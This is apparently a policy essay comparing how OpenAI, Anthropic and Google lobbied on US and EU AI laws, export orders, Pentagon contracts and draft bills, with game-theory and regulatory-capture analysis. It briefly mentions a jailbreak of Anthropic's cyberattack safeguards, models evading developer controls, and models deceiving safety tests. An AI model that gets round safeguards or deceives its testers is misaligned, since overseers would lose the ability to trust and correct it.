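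Signing the code is weak evidence of enthusiasm, because the Act binds these companies whether they sign or not, and companies that sign don't have to prove compliance some other way.

Still, the EU code seems to have constrained OpenAI in a small way. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk under its Preparedness Framework, its main internal safety policy. The code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for meeting the European and Californian rules, and it covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI probably wouldn't have put that risk back into a formal safety document without the code.

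### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and report incidents within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Early versions would also have set up a state agency for frontier models and let the attorney general sue over poor safety practices before anyone got hurt.

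In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. The company wanted them to drop the new agency and mostly replace enforcement before a catastrophe with liability after one, when a court would consider how good a developer's safety plan had been. In August, after Wiener had accepted many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain. Amodei has since said he had "mixed feelings" about the bill, for the same reasons he preferred transparency laws at the time.

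OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the same month, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set such rules. Google objected too. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill.

The federal argument is consistent with Altman's 2023 testimony, when he asked Congress for a national agency. But Congress was not close to passing a comparable law in 2024, so blocking California's bill meant having no rule. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate that requiring approval before release would be disastrous, so OpenAI's objection can't have been only about which government regulated.

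Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said it singled out large models without asking how dangerous their actual uses were.

In its 2024 letters, Anthropic asked California to drop from its bill a new agency and the power to act before harm occurred. In 2026 it asked Congress for both. Amodei can say that the evidence changed in between, and it did. But an agency takes years to hire experts and learn how to test models. If California had kept the agency in the bill and Newsom had signed it, regulators would have had a head start in learning to use the powers Anthropic now wants government to have.

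### The transparency laws

Wiener came back in 2025 with SB 53, which mainly required disclosure and had a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025, asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU code or an agreement with the federal testing centre. That would have spared OpenAI from answering to two regulators, but also have let a voluntary federal agreement replace a state law. Google was quiet in public, while trade groups it belongs to fought the bill.

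The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 was much tougher than the final law. It prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic took no formal position, but its co-founder Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad and might impose huge fines for technical mistakes. Before signing the bill in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes removed the prohibition on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result. Amodei counts RAISE among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass, a description that fits the final text better than the original.

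Illinois's SB 315 received the most support. OpenAI and Anthropic backed it throughout, according to the radio station Rewind 93.5. The state Senate passed the bill 52 to 5, according to Capitol News Illinois, and the House passed it 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

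The law firm Akerman estimates that the Illinois law covers perhaps a dozen companies, including all three labs, because it applies only to those with more than $500 million in revenue and models above 10²⁶ operations. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, says it is the first US law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had failed to get audits into the California and New York laws. The audits begin in 2028. If Amodei's forecast of June 2026 is right, the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive before then.

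OpenAI called Illinois's SB 315 "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. OpenAI also had a strategic reason to like the law. MultiState reports that the company describes building a national standard out of matching state laws as "reverse federalism". A company that already has to obey California's law loses little if Illinois copies it. Capitol News Illinois reported that industry lobbyists had urged legislators towards this kind of "de facto" standard.

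Only the state attorneys general can enforce the three laws, so members of the public can't sue a lab under them.

### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei argued against the provision in The New York Times, calling it too blunt and asking for a federal transparency standard instead. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the provision. OpenAI and Google had both asked the White House in March for federal preemption of state AI laws. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

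Supporters of preemption then failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the next serious attempt, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, though industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. That month Anthropic urged Washington not to block state rules until federal standards existed, according to a headline in The American Bazaar. OpenAI's June blueprint also paired preemption with a federal law.

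Anthropic has been fairly consistent, since it opposed preemption in 2025, when there was no federal standard to replace state laws. OpenAI went from asking for relief from state laws to endorsing one in little more than a year. It may have changed its mind about regulation, or concluded that Congress wouldn't act and that three matching state laws were better than fifty different ones.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Outcome |
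|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Lobbied against the high-risk label, then signed the code | Signed the code | Lobbied against the high-risk label, then signed with complaints | In force |
| SB 1047 (California) | Opposed | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Wanted EU or federal commitments to count instead | Endorsed | Publicly quiet | Law since 2025 |
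| RAISE (New York) | Welcomed the final version | Clark criticised the first version; the company backed the final one | Publicly quiet | Signed in 2025 after changes |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Supported | Supported | Publicly quiet | Signed in 2026 |
| Ten-year federal moratorium | Had asked for preemption | Opposed | Lobbyists supported it | Senate removed it in 2025 |

### A subpoena during the fight over SB 53

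Encode, a small nonprofit, sponsored SB 53. In October 2025 its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, accused OpenAI of intimidation. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy had come to the door with a subpoena from OpenAI while California was still debating the bill. The company wanted private messages about SB 53 and Encode's documents about its funding.

OpenAI sent the subpoena as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Calvin alleged that the company was using the case as a pretext to target its critics, and that it had implied Musk was secretly funding Encode (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). Encode denied taking Musk's money.

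OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on social media that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, so it was reasonable to ask who was paying for it. Kwon called such subpoenas routine and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only asked that it match other standards. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote that the episode didn't seem great and that saying so was possibly a career risk.

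Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about funding, but it accounts much less well for the request for messages about a state bill that had little to do with Musk's claims. That request doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to scare Encode, since lawyers often ask for more than they need. But a nonprofit with a handful of staff has to spend time and money answering it, and other groups considering sponsoring a bill will know that they could face the same demand.

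### Campaign money

The largest sums have gone into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that may raise and spend unlimited money on campaigns as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The Brockmans gave it $25 million that year, and another $25 million to a group supporting Trump. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent only about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025.

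Leading the Future wants a single national AI policy and supports candidates who favour light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Goldman reports that people consider Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, a force behind the group. In April 2026 Calvin praised some of OpenAI's new ideas on audits and incident reports, but asked the company to stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing".

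Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026. Two former congressmen, one Republican and one Democrat, lead the group, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards and opposes preempting state AI rules unless strong federal ones replace them. After the November elections, Transformer judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that pro-safety groups had done well.

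OpenAI can fairly say that Brockman's donations are personal. But he signed the White House Accord for OpenAI and co-wrote its November essay on limiting superintelligence. A legislator considering whether to sponsor a strict AI bill will probably care more about a hostile advertising campaign than about whether Brockman or OpenAI paid for it.

Anthropic's donations raise a similar problem because they could make a legislator reluctant to criticise the company. The policies it supports would also restrict its rivals. The public can tell what each donor wants by reading the groups' stated aims, and the two sets of donations supported opposing positions on preemption.

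### The Pentagon and "any lawful use"

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within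 180 days.

Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and Trump banned its products across the government. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic sued twice because Hegseth had used two different laws (Anthropic's appeal brief, 2026). It won one case in August, when Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans, ruling that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company it called a danger, which didn't fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

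Even after Lin's ruling, the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority accepted Hegseth's worry that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation.

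A general has good reason not to depend on software whose supplier can object to a mission. But Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government can decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On this argument, the government doesn't also need the supply-risk label, which it normally reserves for companies from countries it considers adversaries.

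The Pentagon's designation was nearly the opposite of the regulation that Anthropic wants. It punished the company for having too many safeguards and did nothing to make Claude safer for anyone else. Amodei's June proposals for limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance are a closer comparison. Anthropic had tried to impose such limits through a contract, which let a private company decide what the military could do. If the limits were in a statute, lawmakers would set them in public, and they would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

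Within hours of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement respected limits on surveillance and the use of force similar to Anthropic's, though it also accepted all lawful uses. A year earlier, Google had removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote.

### The Commerce Department's order

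In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't say why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter in News Times (2026).

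Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. The same evening it published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop people from using Fable for cyberattacks. It said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

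Administration officials give a different account. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had raised concerns about jailbreaks, and officials say Anthropic didn't take them seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico's report that Amodei had also resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The government hasn't published that evaluation, so outsiders can't tell who was right about the jailbreak.

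The order's legal basis was shaky. The Commerce Department has often sent chip companies similar private letters about particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had said in three earlier opinions that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it didn't clearly have that power already. Anthropic negotiated rather than suing, though one of its customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

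On 26 June Lutnick let an approved list of US organizations use Mythos again. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, the department withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of the risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic promised to give the government its frontier models for testing before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The testing promise mostly continued existing practice, since the US government had already helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

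In its statement, Anthropic again asked for a government power to block dangerous models, but objected to how officials had acted. It wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its proposal would have protected against arbitrary decisions and required an outside assessment before a model could be blocked. Lutnick's letter was private, applied to one company and came without written evidence. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler confirmed in July that no other department had to review the letter.

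A fair process might still have reached the same decision. Cyberattacks are one of the four risks for which Anthropic would let the government block a model, and an agency could reasonably have been more worried about the jailbreak than the company was. Anthropic would then have received an explanation and been able to contest the decision, but its models might have been off for longer than 18 days.

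Export controls are also a poor tool for stopping misuse because they restrict foreigners based on nationality. The order cut off everyone's access to the models only because Anthropic had no way to check every user's nationality. If it had been able to, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a Canadian hospital could not.

Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reported that supporters and opponents of AI regulation both disliked the order. The order also affected other labs. The day Lutnick eased the restrictions, another developer, evidently OpenAI, released new models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, calling this a "short-term step". Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary testing process, so a lab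 that refuses a test now risks a letter like the one Anthropic received.

### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked for records of security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The FTC had started the investigation that summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Google was not among the first companies to receive a demand, though the FTC said it would send more.

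*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the FTC's investigation by saying it would "engage constructively". Anthropic responded mainly in the documents for its share sale, where it warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. It also said it would probably continue to receive disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company began pitching the shares (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). People at other AI companies received such demands too, but the agency didn't name them.

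Both labs had asked for a law that makes companies report serious incidents promptly. The FTC is asking for some of the same facts, but months later and to determine whether a company treated consumers unfairly or misled them. The agency has a much weaker case if a lab tells customers that a model is risky and then releases it than if the lab had called the same model safe.

The investigation could still constrain the labs more than the transparency laws do. In past settlements, the FTC has made companies delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data. It can also compare what a lab published about its safeguards with what its staff wrote to each other, which gives some extra force to the safety frameworks that states now require. Lawyers may respond by making those frameworks vaguer. If the demands reach outside evaluators, labs may also become more careful about what they show those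 evaluators.

### Reading intentions from the record

It is often hard to tell from a lab's letters whether it objects to a bill because it dislikes regulation or because it has found a bad clause, so it helps to check which clauses were cut. Changes to California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act removed or weakened the provisions that let the state act before a catastrophe or prohibited a dangerous release. Anthropic asked for some of the California changes, and OpenAI endorsed New York's law only after Governor Hochul had made the changes there.

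A lab's support for a law is weak evidence of its commitment if the law requires little change. SB 53 required almost nothing new of Anthropic, which already published a safety policy. Anthropic gave up a great deal by refusing the Pentagon's terms, so that refusal is much better evidence that it meant what it said about surveillance and autonomous weapons. But a company can stand up to a government and still be bad at accepting a regulator's decision. Anthropic did obey the Commerce Department within hours, but it was facing criminal penalties.

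Much of the relevant conduct is also private. OpenAI's paper on the EU Act took nine months to become public, and trade associations let a company oppose a bill without signing anything. Google has the smallest public record of the three on state laws, which makes its conduct the hardest to judge but doesn't necessarily mean it is the most cooperative.

People within a company can also have different intentions. While OpenAI's policy staff were praising audits, its president was funding a campaign group that attacked the legislator who wrote an AI safety law. Hassabis can sincerely want a strong testing body while Google's lobbyists work against the states. The lobbyists' record is probably the better guide to what a lab will do about a particular bill, because they will be in the room when legislators negotiate the amendments.

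## Would these plans let governments constrain the labs, or only approve what they do?

Some of these plans would constrain the labs. The agency OpenAI proposed in 2023, Anthropic's June 2026 framework and the later stage of Hassabis's US testing body would all let someone outside the lab block a release. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint and the White House Accord would leave the release decision with the lab, even when its testers disagree.

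### One dangerous model under five plans

Suppose a lab wants to release a new model next month. Outside testers ask the model to break into a copy of a power company's network, and it succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts. They estimate that a real attack could black out a city for two days and do $400 million of damage. The lab replies that the testers switched off the monitoring that would catch a real attacker within minutes, and that a rival already sells a model nearly as good at this. Both sides have a point, so somebody has to decide whether the lab can release the model.

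Under OpenAI's 2023 proposal, the international agency would decide. It could restrict how widely the lab deploys the model, for example by allowing only security companies to use it. But OpenAI expected companies to adopt the rules voluntarily at first, and at that stage the lab could ignore the testers.

Under OpenAI's 2026 blueprint, the lab would decide what to do about a model that did badly in its safety evaluation. CAISI could recommend stronger safeguards, and the lab would have to publish the finding and its response. The government purchasing rule wouldn't add much pressure, because OpenAI wants agencies to avoid frontier systems "that have not undergone a recognized safety evaluation", and this model would already have undergone one.

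Under Anthropic's June framework, the government would decide whether to allow the release, since cyberattacks are one of the four risks the framework covers. The Institute for Security and Technology says this differs sharply from OpenAI's answer. Officials could block the release only if they found the risk unacceptable in light of the test. If Congress had passed the lighter version, they could only fine the lab.

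Hassabis has proposed an international inspectorate and a US body. He hasn't said whether the inspectorate could stop a project. The US body would let a lab decide whether to go ahead while testing is voluntary. Once testing became compulsory, the lab couldn't sell a model in the United States if it had failed the tests.

The White House Accord seems to let each lab choose its own auditor. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its instruction that companies "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". If the lab's monitoring works as designed, the auditor may have nothing to report.

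The administration's own testing scheme, set out in the June order, also relies on incentives to take part and does not make release depend on government approval, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The four questions from the opening section give a fuller comparison.

| Plan | Who sets the standard? | Can an outside body say no? | What if that body is late? | Would the plan bind its proposer? |
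|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | The international agency | Yes, to a deployment | Left open | Not for its 2023 models, but for later ones above the threshold |
| OpenAI, 2026 | CAISI designs the tests, but the lab decides how much risk to accept | No | The lab may release | Yes, to testing, audits and disclosure |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | The government | Yes, to a release, unless Congress chooses fines alone | Left open | Yes |
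| Hassabis's US body, July 2026 | The body itself, with mostly industry funding | Only once testing is compulsory | The lab may release at first; later the model presumably waits | Yes, once testing is compulsory |
| White House Accord | Each company | No | No public body has to act | Only to promises |

Late tests could matter as much as the veto. Suppose the labs finish 30 models a year that need a test, each test takes a team four weeks, and the agency can afford two teams. Each team can do 13 tests a year, which leaves four models untested. OpenAI's blueprint would let the labs release those four anyway, while a rule that every model must pass before release would delay them until they passed.

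### The bill that leaked in October

Anthropic's draft bill is much narrower than the June framework it is based on. Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing the confidential draft to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft omits automated AI research, the fourth risk in the framework.

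Under this draft, the government would struggle to stop the imagined model. The expected damage of $400 million is too low to qualify. Officials could instead try to show that the blackout would seriously hurt more than 50 people, which is plausible if hospitals lose power. They would then have to show that the risk was imminent, although nobody was known to be planning an attack.

The draft bill would also let labs pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. This would keep labs from paying more for a favorable result, but a lab could still decline to rehire a strict evaluator. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The bill would also preempt some state AI laws.

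Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He argued that it might even make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. In June the Commerce Department forced two models offline without having to meet any dollar threshold, though Congress hasn't given anyone a clear power to block a model. If a law allowed blocking only above $1 billion, a lab could ask a court to throw out an order like that one. Hashim also worried that passing a weak bill would forestall a stronger one.

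*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that safety advocates, who are often Anthropic's allies, were "viscerally angry" about the company's leaked draft AI bill. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a company known for promoting safety that suddenly had to defend itself. Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

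Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said policymakers had wanted to see what the June framework would look like as a bill. He said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because some of Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that when a company circulates a bill, it tells Congress what the company is asking for. This is a fair point, because legislators usually bargain down from a first draft.

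In October, a spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei said on 7 December that he hadn't read the text and that the team had gone beyond its task. The two statements are somewhat inconsistent.

A high threshold is defensible. Anthropic had lost its two strongest models for up to 18 days because of an order that gave no reasons. Strict criteria would protect any company from that, but they would also protect a company that has misjudged its model's risks. In his November essay, Amodei asked for far broader government powers, including the power to act without an imminent danger. Outsiders can't tell whether the backlash changed Anthropic's position or he would have asked for this anyway.

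### Why a lab might want a law against itself

A company that asks for a law to restrict it may well mean it. Take the two labs from the earlier example of a race, but suppose that a lab that slows down alone still earns something from its existing models:

- Both slow down: 3 each.
- Both race: 2 each.
- One races while the other slows down: 4 for the racer, 1 for the other.

Racing is still each lab's best choice. A lab that races gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races, so both labs race and get 2 each.

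Now suppose the government imposes a penalty of 1.5 on any lab that races. Racing against a slow rival brings 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 from slowing down. Racing against another racer brings 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 from slowing down. Both labs therefore slow down, and neither incurs the penalty. Each gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get without the penalty, so it makes sense for both to lobby for the law.

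The expected penalty for racing has to be more than 1, so it matters how often the government catches a lab that races. If the penalty is 1.5 and the government catches racing half the time, the expected penalty is only 0.75, and both labs go back to racing. The government would have to catch it more than two-thirds of the time. A sincere lab therefore has a good reason to want evaluators inside its rivals and to accept them itself.

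The law also has to cover every serious competitor. Suppose the rival is in another country and will race regardless. The lab at home would get 2 by racing without the law, but under the law it gets only 0.5 if it races or 1 if it slows down. This may be why OpenAI wants an international limit but not a US veto.

### How regulation can benefit the companies it regulates

In his 1971 paper "The Theory of Economic Regulation", the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and that it mainly serves them, whereas a common view at the time was that governments regulate industries to protect the public. A state can do things for companies that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. Stigler noted that the board that regulated American airlines hadn't allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

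This can happen because companies have more reason to pay attention than the public does. If a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million customers to five companies, each customer loses a dollar and each company gains $20 million. The companies hire lobbyists, supply the experts and attend the meetings, while most customers never hear about the rule. The result is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. This doesn't require bribery, and the officials may believe they are protecting the public.

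The cost of complying with a safety rule can keep new competitors out of the market. Suppose compliance costs every AI company $50 million a year, regardless of size. An established lab with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it on compliance. A newcomer that expected to make $40 million in profit on $150 million in revenue would instead lose $10 million, so it would stay out.

If the newcomer would have taken $120 million of the established lab's profit, the lab has paid $50 million to keep $120 million and is $70 million better off. It can also truthfully tell the public that the law costs it money.

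### The same request fits both explanations

A lab would ask for mandatory testing of frontier models whether it wanted to escape a dangerous race or keep newcomers out. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". An equal slowdown may be the only kind that every lab would accept, because none would have to fall behind. But it would also preserve the existing ranking, which by Karpf's account had Anthropic in front.

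Cigarette advertising is a good historical example. In 1969 American tobacco companies offered to jointly stop advertising on television and radio, and asked Congress for the antitrust protection they needed to do so. Congress instead banned the advertisements from January 1971. The companies had been spending heavily to take customers from one another, so they could save money if they all stopped. The ban also made it harder to launch a new brand. Both effects seem to partly explain the companies' offer, and similar ones may partly explain why AI companies support regulation.

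To tell the explanations apart, it helps to look at the details of what each lab requests.

A lab's position on exemptions for small companies is useful evidence of its motives, because an exemption removes the lab's benefit in the compliance example. If the newcomer doesn't have to comply, it enters the market, and the established lab loses the $120 million in profit but still pays the $50 million. A lab that only wanted protection from competitors would oppose the exemption, but Anthropic has asked for one.

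The exemptions may work less well than they appear to. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, notes that start-ups dispute whether the $500 million revenue thresholds in the California and New York laws spare them the burden. For example, a large customer might demand the same paperwork from all its suppliers, including start-ups. Frazier, who directs a University of Texas programme on AI law, also warns that high compliance costs and vague safety standards can concentrate power in established companies.

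Anthropic's exemption would not cover a new lab that spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research and has no revenue. This is probably the kind of newcomer that the established labs fear most. It could also build a model as dangerous as theirs, so there is a legitimate safety reason to apply the rules to it. Hassabis's plan could similarly benefit Google because it would cover open models, which anyone can download and which compete with Google's paid products. But nobody can recall an open model after its release, which is a good reason to test it first.

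A lab's support for a rule that would burden it is also evidence of sincerity, especially when the rule would burden its rivals less. Disclosure rules place little burden on Anthropic. A wait before using a new model for AI research should hold back the leading lab more than its rivals, since it has the best model and the most to gain from using it. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than its support for disclosure. For OpenAI, the best evidence may be its September request for mandatory reports of incidents during development, because its own models had just caused a serious incident.

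Companies can also make financial sacrifices that no law requires. Karpf argued in September that Amodei wasn't worried enough about AI to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Basu reports that Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". But the delay wouldn't leave OpenAI short of money, because it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

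A lab's support for a regulator that can refuse models is harder to interpret. A lab that wants to stop its rivals from racing needs such a regulator and has to accept that its own models might be refused, a risk it wouldn't need to take just to burden newcomers with paperwork. But the airline regulator Stigler described also had the power to refuse, and used it to keep newcomers out. Supporting a veto is good evidence of a lab's sincerity only if the regulator is independent and applies the same criteria to everyone.

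By these measures, Anthropic's June and November proposals look more like attempts to bind the whole industry than to protect one company, but its October draft looks less like one. OpenAI's blueprint includes some burdensome duties but no power to refuse approval. Hassabis's compulsory stage would include that power, but Google hasn't said it would accept it.

The government's own testing scheme shows one sign of capture. Several large AI companies reviewed a draft of the unpublished August framework at the White House. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of companies that might take part would know the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy about this. A newcomer can't prepare for a test whose rules it can't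 read. Secrecy might make the tests harder to cheat, and there is no public evidence that the large labs asked for it, but they still benefit from it.

### The argument over motives

Stigler's work makes it easy to understand why David Sacks alleged "regulatory capture" in November. Anthropic would help design rules that it is unusually well prepared to follow, and the agency would need expert staff when many of the experts work at the labs. Conservative critics were sceptical too. Terry (2026) said in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

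But the same theory is an even stronger objection to self-regulation, which Sacks prefers. After the companies signed the White House Accord, he said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", as Basu reports. If companies can capture an agency meant to police them, they shouldn't be trusted to police themselves. Sacks could correctly reply that self-regulation can't keep out newcomers by law, but it also wouldn't stop a dangerous release by an established lab.

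A different objection is that officials don't know enough. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, asks why the government would judge safety better than the people who build AI. It quotes Amodei's own warnings that smarter models are better at deceiving tests and that researchers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside them. AI regulators have nothing comparable to the decades of crashes that aviation regulators can study.

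A regulator can be useful without knowing more than the company. A building inspector usually knows less about a building than its architect does, but doesn't lose money if the building opens late. The objection that regulators know less than the labs is stronger for approvals. If a model can fool the lab's tests, it can probably fool the government's too, and an official approval might make customers less careful.

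Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he says, but considers it a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation even if its leaders mean well. He would rather see existing agencies use their powers, and cites a remark by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could be much more aggressive. The agency has since sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. But its powers mostly concern unfairness and deception, so it would struggle to limit how fast an honest company trains its models.

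Karpf also has a practical objection to embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs that pay around $400,000 a year. If an evaluator earns a fifth of that, Karpf expects them to apply for a job at Anthropic eventually. If the evaluator earns as much as the staff, he suspects the money would come from funders with a stake in Anthropic. In either case, the evaluator has a reason not to upset the company.

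Congress could fix much of this by charging the labs a fee and letting a regulator hire the evaluators and assign them to labs. The US agency that supervises national banks already runs mainly on fees from those banks and sets its own pay scales. Some evaluators would still leave to work for the labs, but no lab could choose its own evaluator or stop paying a strict one.

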